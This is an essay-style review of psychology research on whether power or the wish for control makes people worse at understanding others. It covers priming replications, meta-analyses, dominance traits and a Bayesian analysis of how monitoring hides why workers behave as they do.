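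The failure to replicate is hard to blame on poor execution. Ebersole and colleagues asked the original researchers for their materials and advice, and they thank Galinsky and Inesi for suggestions. They found that the prime worked no better on participants who had written longer essays. The participants weren't generally careless, since they showed a large Stroop effect, meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word like "red" when it appeared in blue. Only about 5% of the separate samples gave a significant difference on the e-mail task, roughly what chance would produce.

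The high-power groups in the two experiments gave almost identical average ratings, 3.74 and 3.75, but the low-power group averaged 4.84 in the original and 3.80 in the replication. So the original result may have come more from about 20 low-power students who happened to rate the message as unusually sincere than from any effect of power on the others. This suggests that the original result was largely chance, though it isn't certain because the samples came from different places.

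The forehead task has not replicated well either. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in a conference poster titled *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33. This ratio compares the two groups' odds of making a drawing that faces inwards, which are the number of people who drew it that way divided by the number who didn't, so a ratio of 1 means that power made no difference. The percentages in the original experiment give a ratio of about 3.6. The new interval rules out an effect of that size, whichever group comes first in the comparison, but it is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

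### The opposite result

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009), in *Give a person power and he or she will show interpersonal sensitivity*, found the reverse of Galinsky and colleagues' face-reading result. In four studies, each with a different test of how accurately participants assessed other people, those with high power were consistently more accurate than those with low power. In one study, 76 participants interacted in high-power or low-power positions. In another, 134 participants saw words related to high power, low power or neither. In a third, 96 participants recalled a situation in which they had felt powerful or powerless, or did a control task. Feeling respected and proud explained part of the advantage.

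Comparing only high-power and low-power people can't show which group has changed. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall included neutral groups in some studies, and Hall and colleagues report that the neutral participants in these studies were about as accurate as the low-power ones. The difference therefore seems to come from power making people more accurate, not from a lack of power making them less accurate.

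These studies deserve the same suspicion as Galinsky and colleagues' experiments, because they are small and two of them rely on priming. Writing an essay about power had no detectable effect on nearly 3,000 people thinking about an e-mail, so it would be surprising if remembering power had a large effect on 96 people judging others. The study in which participants took positions and interacted is harder to dismiss on these grounds, but it had only 76 participants. The 2009 results therefore don't establish that power improves accuracy, though they make it very hard to maintain that power reliably reduces it.

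### More than ninety studies together

Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu later pooled more than 90 studies in a meta-analysis. They distinguished four kinds of power: a position or frame of mind that experimenters created, social class, a dominant personality, and rank that people had achieved, for instance in a company. They also distinguished two kinds of accuracy. Inference means working out someone's states or traits from how they look, sound or behave, and recall means remembering what they said or did. In most studies participants judged recordings or photographs, and in the rest they judged someone they had interacted with.

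Power had no overall link to accurate inference in the studies that used recordings or photographs, but some narrower comparisons showed a difference.

| Kind of power | Kind of accuracy | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social class | Inference | Recordings or photographs | Higher class, more accurate |
| Position created by experimenters | Recall | Recorded or written material | Higher position, remembered more |
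| Dominant personality | Inference | Recordings or photographs | No overall link |
| Position created by experimenters | Inference | Live interaction | Higher position, less accurate, but hard to interpret |

The result on recall is the hardest to reconcile with Fiske's account, because if powerful people pay less attention to others, they should remember less about them. It draws on experiments such as Overbeck and Park's, in which participants with more power remembered more of what others had said. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that powerful people may store such information because it could be useful for their goals. If so, they could remember what people say even if they are interested in them only as a means to those goals.

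Social class is a poor proxy for power over someone. A rich person who judges emotions from a stranger's voice has no control over the stranger. Richer participants may also do better at this task because they have had more education or more practice with tests.

Achieved rank is closer to the supervisor's situation, but it raises the problem of selection, because people who read others well may be more likely to get promoted. Suppose future supervisors correctly judge 75% of the emotions in a test and everyone else judges 65% correctly. If power then lowers the supervisors' scores by ten points, researchers who test both groups afterwards will find no difference and miss the decline. If power instead has no effect, the supervisors will still score higher, and it will look as if power improved their accuracy. Only experiments that assign power at random, or studies that test people before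 and after promotion, can distinguish the effects of power from those of selection.

Only the live interactions in the table support the idea that power makes people less accurate, but they have a flaw that Hall and colleagues consider serious. How well one person reads another depends partly on how clearly the other person expresses things. Suppose the supervisor correctly identifies the operator's feelings 50% of the time, and he identifies hers 70% of the time. Researchers then play recordings of the conversation to outsiders who have no power over anyone. If the outsiders also identify his feelings 50% of the time and hers 70%, she reads him as well as they do, and he is just harder to read.

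In a 1968 experiment by Alkire and others, members of a college sorority and students who hoped to join it described shapes to each other without showing them. The members understood the newcomers better than the newcomers understood them. Independent listeners who heard the recordings found the members' descriptions less clear, which explained why the newcomers had done worse. Hall and colleagues know of only two other studies that fully corrected for the clarity of the partner's expression, and in both, it also accounted for how accurate people were.

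The correction is essential for judging whether power reduces attention, but the supervisor's model of the operator may still be poor. If the operator hides his feelings because she can dismiss him, her power has made her model of him worse without making her less attentive.

The meta-analysis has two other limitations. Two of its three authors had also run the 2009 experiments whose results favoured the powerful, so a similar analysis by researchers with no such stake would help. More importantly, nearly all the studies tested whether people could recognise emotions. A supervisor could recognise that operators are annoyed without knowing whether they care about the callers. Hall and colleagues see little theoretical justification for the focus on emotions and recommend testing judgements of attitudes and opinions, which are closer to values.

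### A larger meta-analysis about something else

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) published a far larger meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power*. They combined 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants in total, and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well.

Sabey and colleagues measured the eight outcomes that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's theory makes predictions about: attention to rewards and to threats, automatic and controlled thinking, positive and negative feelings, and disinhibited and inhibited behaviour. None of these is accuracy about other people, so the study doesn't show whether power reduces that accuracy. Attention to rewards comes closest to Fiske's concern with attention, but a supervisor who is very alert to rewards can still know her staff well if the rewards come from them.

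The finding that powerful people think more automatically doesn't show that they are right less often. Power was supposed to cause errors by making people think automatically and so stereotype others, but a quick, general impression can help with some judgements. Hall and colleagues cite evidence that people who take in the big picture instead of the details can be better at recognising emotions in faces.

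Sabey and colleagues found that power affects behaviour largely through feelings, and less through thought and attention. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an article from Arizona State University's W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey says that power, like caffeine, strengthens tendencies people already have, both helpful and aggressive. If that is right, the average effect of power on how well people understand others may be the wrong thing to measure. Power could make a curious supervisor more curious and an indifferent one more indifferent, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

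### Remembering power and having it

A weakness of many of the experiments on both sides is that they never gave anyone power. More than half of the experiments on power manipulated only how powerful participants felt, and fewer than a third changed the actual relationship between people, according to a count by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) in *Low power individuals in social power research*, cited in Khademi's *Interpersonal Power in Organizational Context* (2020).

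This matters most for the explanation that powerful people neglect others because they no longer need them. A student who writes about having been captain of a team depends on the same people after writing the essay as before, and no one's pay or grades now depend on the student's decisions. If the explanation is right, the essay cannot reproduce the cause, so we learn little from its failure to reproduce the effect. So although Many Labs 3 is strong evidence against one experiment, it is weak evidence about supervisors.

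Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Khademi argues that primes are prone to it because asking people to write about power makes the topic of the experiment obvious. The expected result may be obvious too, since students in two studies described by Hall and colleagues said that people with high rank or dominant personalities pay less attention to others. Participants who shared that belief and wanted to be helpful could have produced a false positive in a small experiment, although the prime evidently didn't influence participants in either direction in Many Labs 3.

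Holding power may also have effects that merely feeling powerful does not. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 results and separated objective power, which comes with a position, from the subjective feeling of having influence. Objective power made people feel more powerful, which led them to act more boldly and hold back less, but it also had a direct effect that made them more restrained. An experiment that induces only the feeling of power would miss this direct effect.

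Wei and Jiao studied behaviour, not accuracy, but one plausible cause of the restraint would also affect accuracy. According to Khademi, Tost argued in 2019 that people who hold real power become aware of who depends on them and feel responsible for them. A supervisor deciding whether an operator keeps his job might think harder about his circumstances than a student who has spent ten minutes remembering being in charge. She might equally avoid thinking about them because the decision is unpleasant, and priming experiments can't show which happens.

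Better experiments would give participants control over something others want, such as money, and pay participants so that they gain at other people's expense. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2015), call for research on actual power with real incentives, and insist on separating the effect of power from the predisposition to seek it. Random assignment does separate them, but it shows only how power affects the average student, not how it affects the people who would have competed for it.

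### What survives

Holding power has no dependable effect on how well people read others. The evidence that it generally makes people worse at this came mainly from a few small experiments, and other researchers directly repeated only two of the tasks and found no clear effect in either. The evidence that power generally makes people better at it is also thin. A narrower claim about attention is fairly well supported. Compared with less powerful people, powerful people talk more, have higher visual dominance ratios (time spent looking at the other person while speaking, relative to while listening) and take more interest in what is useful to them. This claim still depends partly on experiments that used priming.

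The remaining evidence suggests that how accurately powerful people read others depends on what they want to do with their power. Schmid Mast and colleagues conclude that people who see power as a responsibility towards others read people better than those who see it as an opportunity for personal gain. They also point out that people with high status, meaning those whom others respect, consider others' perspectives more than people who only have power. Someone who ignores what others think will find it harder to keep their respect than to keep a job title. People with status therefore still depend on others, which Fiske's account would predict keeps them attentive.

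Correlations of this kind can't show that the motive causes the accuracy, since people who understand others well may come to feel responsible for them. The fourth study by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall is more informative. They told 157 participants to identify with an empathic, egoistic or neutral leadership style, then tested how accurately they assessed other people. Those who adopted the empathic style were more accurate than those who adopted the egoistic one.

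Here the experimenters assigned leaders a motive, so the study comes closer than other research on power to testing the hypothesis, though it is still not a direct test. Hall and colleagues could point to few other deliberate tests of this kind. An egoistic leader wants to benefit herself, and may or may not care whether others do as she says. Nobody paid the participants for getting their way or for understanding anyone. Comparing empathic with egoistic leaders also leaves it unclear whether egoism made people less accurate or empathy made them more accurate. Egoism degraded leaders' understanding of other people only if egoistic leaders did worse than neutral ones.

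## Whether people who want control read others worse

Experiments on leadership styles give only partial evidence of what wanting control does. Studies that gave powerful participants different duties or goals come closer to showing it, as do studies of people whose personalities incline them to dominate.

### What a powerful person's job requires

Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, doubted Fiske's claim that powerful people neglect the individuals under them, because a boss who knows nothing about her staff will do her job badly. They asked undergraduates to play either professors or students in an e-mail exchange with four other people, who were in fact scripted characters on a computer. One character was always irresponsible, one was rigid, one was competent and one was unintelligent. The professors decided on requests, while the students could only make them and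 wait for an answer.

Every message contained one fact relevant to the request (the sender had left an assignment until the last minute) and one irrelevant fact (he used to play on the amateur golf circuit). Professors and students saw the same facts, so neither group had partners who were easier to read. This avoids the main flaw of the experiments with live interaction.

Overbeck and Park analysed the results of 82 participants. The professors remembered an average of 5.76 of the 12 relevant facts along with who had written them, and the students remembered 1.59. For the irrelevant facts, the averages were 2.43 and 1.49, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professors were also better at matching facts to senders when the computer showed them the facts again, and they rated the four personalities more accurately.

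The professors might have done better only because their decisions required them to think about each message, or because playing a professor was new to them. So Overbeck and Park ran a second study, in which 84 participants played judges and attorneys, roles none of them had experience with. They also made the attorneys summarise each reply and plan what to do next. The judges still remembered more, but their lead in relevant facts was 1.0 standard deviations, compared with about 1.6 for the professors. The extra thinking that decisions require probably explains part of the original gap.

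In a third study, with 86 participants, the judges also had to decide how to run the court, for example how to cover for a retiring colleague, while the attorneys only read and summarised those decisions. Overbeck and Park removed one of the four scripts and half of the messages to make time for this. The table gives the results for relevant facts in all three studies.

| | Powerful: remembered unprompted | Powerless: remembered unprompted | Powerful: matched to sender | Powerless: matched to sender | Matched by guessing |
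|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 48% | 13% | 71% | 39% | 25% |
| Study 2 | 45% | 21% | 70% | 52% | 25% |
| Study 3 | 78% | 59% | 86% | 85% | 33% |

The judges in Study 3 still remembered more of what people had written, but they were no longer better at knowing who had written it. Overbeck and Park think that the judges' duties to the organisation had drawn their attention away from the individuals. In a further study, they gave participants digits to rehearse instead, and the powerful kept their advantage. This counts against Fiske's idea that overload alone makes bosses inattentive, and suggests that the effect depends on whether the competing work is part of the boss's own job.

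Some of this may simply reflect an easier task. In the table, both judges and attorneys got better at matching facts to senders because there were fewer people and messages to keep apart, and with scores around 85% there was little room left for a difference. Study 3 also had no group of judges without administrative duties, so the comparison is between separate experiments. The difference in how the two groups rated similarity is harder to explain away. The attorneys correctly saw the irresponsible and the rigid person as more alike than either was to the competent one (4.05 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale), and the judges did not (3.16 against 3.33).

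These participants had to decide on requests and had not been told to get their way. They best remembered the facts that helped them decide. A supervisor with the same habits would remember why an operator asked for Friday off but forget what the operator does at weekends, which may reveal more about what he cares about.

In *Powerful perceivers, powerless objects*, Overbeck and Park (2006) instructed some power-holders to ensure other people's well-being and others to boost overall performance. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports that those responsible for well-being treated people more considerately. Guinote's 2017 review, *How Power Affects People*, cites Overbeck and Park's work as evidence that powerful people adapt their attention to the task more than powerless people do. In one of Guinote's own experiments, participants described either a work day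 or a leisure day, then read information about work and about social life. Those with power concentrated more on the information that suited the day they had described.

These experiments come closer to testing the hypothesis than studies of power alone, because the experimenters chose the goal. A manager who has to raise performance needs her staff to act in a certain way, so in a mild sense she seeks control. A manager responsible for their well-being needs to know what is good for them. If managers pay attention to what their goal requires, the two will notice different things about the same staff. But a considerate manager can still be wrong about her staff, and one who wants more output may learn a great deal about them if output depends on it.

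Power may also amplify a concern for others that people already have. In three studies published in 2011, Côté, Kraus and colleagues found that people who cared more about others read them more accurately, but mainly if they had power. In one study they induced both concern and a feeling of power, and the concern improved participants' judgements of a stranger's emotions only if they had been made to feel powerful. This result depends on the same kind of brief laboratory induction that failed in Many Labs 3, so it needs repeating on a larger scale. The studies also compared people who care more about others with people who care less, and someone who cares little about others may not want to control them.

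### People who like to dominate

The personality trait closest to control-seeking is dominance, which Guinote defines as motivated behaviour aimed at increasing one's power in relation to others. The fit is imperfect, because Guinote also cites research in which people sought power mainly to have more control over their own lives. An operator who wants to become a supervisor so that nobody can listen in on his calls would score as wanting power, even if he has no wish to direct anyone.

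Moeller, Ewing Lee and Robinson (2011), in *You Never Think About My Feelings*, argued that dominating people works best when you more or less ignore their emotions, while submitting to them works best when you notice their emotions. They tested this in two studies with a total of 232 participants. Dominant people were worse at recognising emotions, from audio and video clips in one study and from faces in the other.

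Suslow, Lemster and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal problems and recognition of facial emotions in healthy individuals*, found a similar but less consistent pattern. They showed 190 young adults, most of them students, photographs of faces for 0.7 seconds each and asked which emotion each face expressed. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their difficulties with other people, which yields a score for "agency". Being domineering, intrusive or vindictive raises the score, and being timid, withdrawn or easily exploited lowers it. Participants with higher scores were worse at recognising anger and disgust, even after the researchers adjusted for gender and anxious or depressed mood.

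The result fits the hypothesis, since a controller would most expect to see anger and disgust on the faces of people who resent being controlled. But the correlation could come largely from timid people being good at spotting anger, with domineering people no worse than anyone else. The average agency score was −10.7, with a standard deviation of 12.1. Most participants had more trouble standing up to others than with bossing them about, and a person with a score of zero was already well above average. Suslow and colleagues also expected high scorers to be worse at recognising fear, and warm, sociable people to be better at reading faces generally, but the results supported neither prediction.

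Studies of related traits give mixed results. *Narcissism predicts noise perception but not signal decoding in emotion* (2023) reports two studies, with 147 and 521 participants, of people with an inflated view of their own abilities and importance. They were not significantly worse at recognising emotions in faces, though the larger study found a non-significant trend in that direction. Psychopathy, which combines callousness with manipulation and impulsiveness, is more clearly linked to poor emotion recognition. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, *Not just fear and sadness*, found that people with psychopathy were worse at recognising a range of emotions in faces and voices. Suslow and colleagues mention a more recent study of psychopathy's component traits, in which social dominance and a lack of anxiety were associated with poorer recognition of fear and anger.

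The counter-thesis's plainest prediction is that people high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others coldly for one's own ends, should be good at working out what others think. Paal and Bereczkei looked for this in their 2007 study, *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, and did not find it. The participants who were better at working out what others think were more cooperative.

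People with traits that involve wanting to dominate or use others tend to read emotions slightly worse than other people or about as well, and seldom better. In the meta-analysis of more than 90 studies, egoistic or aggressive dominance was associated with lower accuracy and responsible dominance with higher, which is why dominance as a whole showed no link.

Like most of the research on power, these studies mainly tested whether people could recognise emotions. Psychologists can run a richer test by filming a person in conversation, then having that person watch the film and report what they were thinking and feeling at various moments. Others watch the same film and guess those thoughts and feelings. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, report that success depends more on the person's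 words than on their facial expressions or gestures. In the few studies they know of that used both kinds of test, the scores were unrelated. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* (2023) likewise concludes that the two tests seem to measure different processes, at least when people talk about their own bad experiences.

A dominant supervisor could therefore be poor at reading faces and still know, from listening to an operator, that the operator thinks the script insults the callers. The photographs also show strangers from whom the participant wants nothing. If people who seek control study only those they hope to influence, this kind of test will miss whatever skill they have.

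### Whether manipulation needs mind-reading

Evolutionary biologists have given the counter-thesis its most ambitious form. In *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984), John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection favours animals that can tell what others are about to do, and also favours animals that exploit this ability in others. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so rivals that flee when they see bared teeth avoid being bitten. Once rivals react this way, a dog can drive them off just by baring its teeth. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) gathered arguments that primates became intelligent largely because of the demands of living with other clever primates, including the need to outwit them.

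By "mind-reading", Krebs and Dawkins meant predicting behaviour from cues, which the rival can do without any idea of what the dog wants. The dog needs even less understanding, since selection can favour baring the teeth whether or not the dog knows why it works. One of Byrne and Whiten's best-known observations may not involve understanding another's mind either. A young baboon watched an adult dig up food, then screamed as if under attack. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food. He might have understood what his mother would believe, or he might have learned from an earlier coincidence that screaming near an adult with food gets him the food.

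The argument is also about why a species has an ability, so it is little help in predicting which members have the most of it. Even if our ancestors became good at reading minds because it helped them deceive each other, all of us inherited the ability, and kind people may use it as much as schemers do. The lack of a link between Machiavellianism and mind-reading therefore doesn't refute the evolutionary account, but it does weaken the inference from that account that people who seek control must understand others well.

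Negotiation studies give better evidence that insight helps a controller. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) separated thinking about an opponent from empathizing with him. In one task, participants negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller wanted the money for a long sailing trip and would need work when he came back, and the buyer needed station managers. A buyer who discovered this could offer a lower price together with a job.

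Negotiators told to imagine what the other side was thinking found such deals more often than negotiators without this instruction. Imagining what the other side was feeling helped less, and across the experiments it sometimes led people to give away too much. These results support the counter-thesis. A person can learn what someone cares about and use it for their own gain without sympathy, and sympathy may even get in the way.

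This success depended on particular conditions, though. The seller was free to walk away and would accept only one kind of offer, so the deal depended on finding out what he wanted. In the terms used earlier for the supervisor's levers, the petrol station is the extreme case, where information about values is most useful. A buyer who could have forced the sale would not have needed to know about the sailing trip. The experimenters also did not vary how much participants wanted to get their way. Every participant wanted a good deal, and some received a hint about how to get one. The hint helped, so not all of them would have taken the other side's perspective without it. The experiments show that controllers can benefit from perspective-taking, but not that wanting control leads people to do it.

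### Why the correlations cannot show what causes the error

If dominant people recognise fewer emotions in a test than others do, the cause could run in either direction. Wanting to dominate may make people stop paying attention to others, as the hypothesis holds, or missing others' emotions may lead people to seem domineering. For example, a supervisor who doesn't notice that an operator is angry will carry on as before, and after enough such episodes her colleagues will describe her as domineering. Suslow and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that missing anger and disgust may contribute to problems with dominance.

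A third factor could produce both the desire for control and the poorer reading of others. Fearless people may push others around because they don't expect retaliation, and may pay little attention to angry faces for the same reason. Suslow and colleagues adjusted for gender and mood, but researchers can't adjust for factors they haven't measured.

The people in these studies are also a selected group. Research on psychopathy often takes place in prisons, where there are few manipulators who read their victims well enough to avoid arrest. Companies may select in the opposite direction, because people rise through empathy and good listening as well as through dominance, as Guinote notes. A prison study could therefore make manipulators look worse at reading others than they generally are, and a study of managers could make dominant people look better at it.

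Even if dominance does make people read others worse, the cause might be a lack of effort rather than ability. Hodges and colleagues compare reading other people's thoughts to memorising phone numbers. Some people are better at it than others, but whether someone knows a given number depends mostly on whether they tried to learn it. Researchers could test this by paying participants for each emotion they recognise. Payment would close the gap if dominant people could already read others but hadn't tried, and would make no difference if they lacked the skill. The distinction matters for the hypothesis because a controller who only lacks motivation can regain an accurate model of others as soon as it becomes useful.

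What people want from someone seems to make them read that person more accurately in some cases and less accurately in others. Hodges and colleagues describe an early study in which people were more accurate about the thoughts and feelings of those they found attractive. In another study, couples discussed how attractive other people were, and participants were worse at reading their partners when the discussion threatened their relationship. Both groups wanted something from the person they were reading, but an accurate reading could help the first group get it, while the second group would have found it painful. Similarly, a supervisor who wants to be obeyed has a reason to notice that an operator is reluctant, but she also has a reason to avoid finding out why he obeys if she wants to believe that he respects her.

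## How exercising control hides the causes of behaviour

A supervisor may want to know why an operator obeys her and still be unable to tell from his record. If nearly everyone works hard while she watches, she learns little about him from seeing him work hard.

### What five good days show

Suppose half of all operators are conscientious. When nobody monitors them, conscientious operators work hard on 90% of days and the others on 30%. When the supervisor monitors them, those rates rise to 95% and 90%. She observes a new operator for five days, and he works hard on all five.

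We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely he is to be conscientious. Because the two kinds are equally common, this is the chance that a conscientious operator would have five good days, divided by the sum of that chance and the same chance for the other kind. If each day is independent of the rest, the results are:

- without monitoring, 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.996
- with monitoring, 0.95⁵ / (0.95⁵ + 0.9⁵) = 0.57

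A supervisor who monitored a worker and allows for her own influence ends up uncertain how he would behave unmonitored. If she forgets her influence, she treats the monitored days as if they were unmonitored and reaches the wrong conclusion.

| After five good days | Not monitored | Monitored, and she allows for it | Monitored, and she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her estimate that he is conscientious | 0.996 | 0.57 | 0.996 |
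| Correct estimate | 0.996 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Her forecast of hard work on an unmonitored day | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| Correct forecast | 90% | 64% | 64% |

Across all operators, including those with fewer than five good days, an observer who makes the best possible guess after five unmonitored days can classify 94% correctly. With monitoring, even a supervisor who reasons perfectly classifies only 59% correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

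The supervisor learns very slowly from further monitoring. If the operator is conscientious, a monitored day provides on average about 1/48 as much evidence of this as an unmonitored day (measured by the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence changes the odds). The supervisor would need about 11 months of monitored working days to learn as much as from one unmonitored working week.

This counts as degradation in the sense of the hypothesis. An agent that only wanted to predict operators, and could observe them unnoticed, would have no reason to interfere and would get the 94%. The controller sees the same number of days and may reason just as well, but her own actions have made her data worse. (Neither of them learns why a conscientious operator works hard.)

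The more control changes behaviour, the more it distorts the data. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* reports a randomised trial in an online labour market, in which digital surveillance had no significant effect on workers' performance on average. If surveillance left each worker's behaviour unchanged, a record made under it would be as informative as one made without it. But the average effect can also be zero when some people work harder under surveillance and others work less, in which case the record would still be misleading.

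### Crediting the control

Controllers can give their own influence too much credit as well as too little. The classic evidence that they give it too much is Strickland's 1958 experiment, in which supervisors trusted the more closely monitored subordinate less. According to an article by Jeffrey Pfeffer, a Stanford professor of organisational behaviour, for the personnel software company Cornerstone, the experimenter had decided at random which subordinate each supervisor would watch more closely, yet supervisors chose the same one again when they could choose whom to watch on a second task. Pfeffer thinks they assumed that subordinate was less trustworthy merely because they had already been watching him.

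The lower trust may have been justified. In the example above, an operator with five good unmonitored days deserves far more confidence than one with five good monitored days. A supervisor who knows less about one subordinate also has a sensible reason to keep watching him. But watching him keeps her from learning much about him, so she will have the same reason next month. She can reason correctly at every step and still monitor the same person for years without finding out whether she needs to.

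David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972) provides clearer evidence that controllers come to think less of the people they control. Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers they could not see, who were in fact his confederates. Half the students could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while the others could only use persuasion.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that supervisors with these powers used them readily. They made 198 attempts to influence the workers and relied on persuasion in only 32. Compared with supervisors without powers, they rated the workers' abilities and value to the company lower, and were less willing to rehire or promote them. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' efforts to their own motivation. About 11 of the 14 supervisors without powers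 (79%) wanted to meet a worker over coffee or a coke, compared with about 5 of the 14 with powers (35%).

Kipnis thought that using control, more than having it, caused the change. Festa (1991) explains the reasoning in *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes*. A manager who says "I insist that you do what I say" and sees the employee comply will reasonably infer that the order caused the compliance. A manager who leaves the decision to the employee is more likely to attribute the employee's behaviour to the employee's own choice. Kipnis suggested that people then feel some contempt for anyone who does not seem to control their own behaviour.

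Bayes' rule supports only the inference about the order. Good work under orders is weaker evidence of motivation than good work without them, so a manager who gives orders should be less impressed by it. But it is not evidence against the employee. In the example, five good monitored days raise the chance that an operator is conscientious from 0.50 to 0.57, and they could lower it only if conscientious operators worked less hard under monitoring than the others did. A manager whose opinion of an employee falls after he does good work under orders is therefore doing more than discounting the evidence. We can't tell from the ratings whether Kipnis's supervisors did this, because that depends on what they thought of the workers at the start.

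Kipnis also found that the more often supervisors with powers tried to influence workers, the lower they rated those workers. This finding is even harder to interpret, since a supervisor who already thinks a worker is lazy will probably send more orders.

In 1981, Kipnis, Schmidt and colleagues avoided that problem by deciding which leaders would exercise control. As Festa describes the experiment, undergraduates led groups making paper aeroplanes and were randomly assigned written instructions to lead either autocratically or democratically. Democratic leaders used less controlling tactics, and leaders who used such tactics thought their workers were more self-motivated and rated them more highly. The ratings depended mainly on what leaders assumed about their workers' motivation. Most of the groups performed well, so the study provides little evidence about how leaders explain failure.

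### Attempts to repeat Kipnis's result

Festa's own experiment was larger, and its results did not support Kipnis. It had 131 leaders, each in charge of two subordinates on a problem-solving task. Festa instructed some to lead autocratically and others democratically, then gave each group a made-up score that was low, average or high. Autocratic and democratic leaders did not differ significantly in how they rated their subordinates. But leaders who believed from the false score that their group had done well thought that they and their subordinates had been more effective.

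If leaders had discounted results that their own orders might have produced, the autocratic ones should have given their subordinates less credit for a high score. The lack of a difference might mean that they ignored their influence, or it might mean that leaders who were only acting a part did not believe they had much influence to discount.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (1997) reports an experiment that points the other way. In it, 282 MBA students thought they were playing either managers or subordinates in the design of a wristwatch advertisement, but all of them played managers. The more involvement and control they felt they had, the more favourably they judged the advertisement, their own ability and the subordinate. Pfeffer attributes this to self-enhancement, the tendency of people to think better of whatever they have helped to make. A controller who takes much of the credit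 for a result may still give some to the person who did the work.

MacLellan's 2013 replication was a pilot with seven students, four with powers and three without. Each student supervised two fictitious subordinates who were supposedly solving sudoku puzzles in the next room, and e-mailed them after each of the first two rounds. MacLellan found no differences in how the two groups rated the subordinates, and only one of the 16 messages from students with powers counted as using them.

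Neither result is much evidence for or against Kipnis's findings. MacLellan counted only threats as a use of power, but all four students who could offer a pay rise did so. Three of the seven students openly questioned whether the subordinates existed. The reward was a ten-dollar gift card regardless of performance, so nobody had anything to gain from better sudoku. With groups of four and three, a yes-or-no question such as whether to meet for coffee gives a statistically significant difference only if everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no. MacLellan suggests that management norms have changed since 1972, but a sample of seven is too small to establish that.

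Kipnis's conclusion therefore rests on small experiments, and the larger ones by Festa and at Stanford do not support it. Some controllers plausibly credit themselves with other people's work, but it is unclear whether exercising control usually lowers their opinion of those people.

### Crediting the person

Schweitzer and colleagues' trust games provide better evidence of error because the trustors were judging real trustees. Strickland's subordinates were fictitious, so a supervisor could not be right or wrong about how they behaved when unwatched.

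The trustees fell roughly into the two kinds that the Bayes calculation assumes. In the first study, 30 of the 42 trustees who knew in advance which rounds were monitored cooperated less in the unmonitored ones. Nine behaved the same in both, and six of them always cooperated. Trustors faced a mixture of opportunists and honest partners who looked much alike when monitored. Yet 29 of the 42 trustors passed money in every round, monitored or not.

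The trustors lost money because of this. In the second study, they started each round with six Singapore dollars and could either keep the money or pass all of it to their partner. When they passed it in unmonitored rounds, they lost about half of it on average. Trustors who weren't asked to forecast their partner's behaviour also reported almost the same trust in monitored and unmonitored rounds (4.44 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have thought of their partner as a trustworthy or untrustworthy person, when the partner's behaviour depended on whether the round was monitored.

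The trustors did respond to evidence. Each time a partner kept the money in a monitored round, the trustor became about 17 percentage points less likely to pass money in an unmonitored round, while each return of the money made passing only about 4 points more likely. This makes sense, because misbehaviour under observation is more informative than good behaviour. In the operator example, one bad monitored day lowers the chance that he is conscientious from 50% to 33%, while one good monitored day raises it only to 51%.

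In the fourth study, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 149 students to imagine the game and analysed the answers of the 117 who had understood it. With no information about their partner, these students expected 41% of trustees to return the money in an unmonitored round. They then imagined that their partner had returned the money in one, two or three monitored rounds.

| Monitored returns imagined | Expected chance of a return when unmonitored | Called the partner "very trustworthy" |
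|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 15.4% |

Schweitzer and colleagues interpret the rise as mistaking compliance for trustworthiness. But a student who allowed correctly for monitoring could have given much the same answers. Suppose that 41% of trustees always return the money, while the rest return it in 90% of monitored rounds and never in unmonitored ones. After three monitored returns, the chance that a partner always returns the money is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.9³), or 49%. The fourth study therefore adds little evidence that people overlook the effect of monitoring. That claim depends on the earlier studies, in which trustors wrongly predicted what real partners would do and lost money by trusting them.

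### When each error is likely

People may attribute good behaviour to the person unless the control is conspicuous. Schweitzer and colleagues discuss a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan, in which people who had seen a partner keep to a contract attributed this to the contract and did not come to trust the partner more. The partner had no choice, so the contract was the obvious explanation. In the trust games, by contrast, a partner who misbehaved in a monitored round risked only that the trustor would stop passing money. Schweitzer and colleagues expect that an explicit penalty, such as dismissal for lateness, would make observers more likely to attribute punctuality to the penalty.

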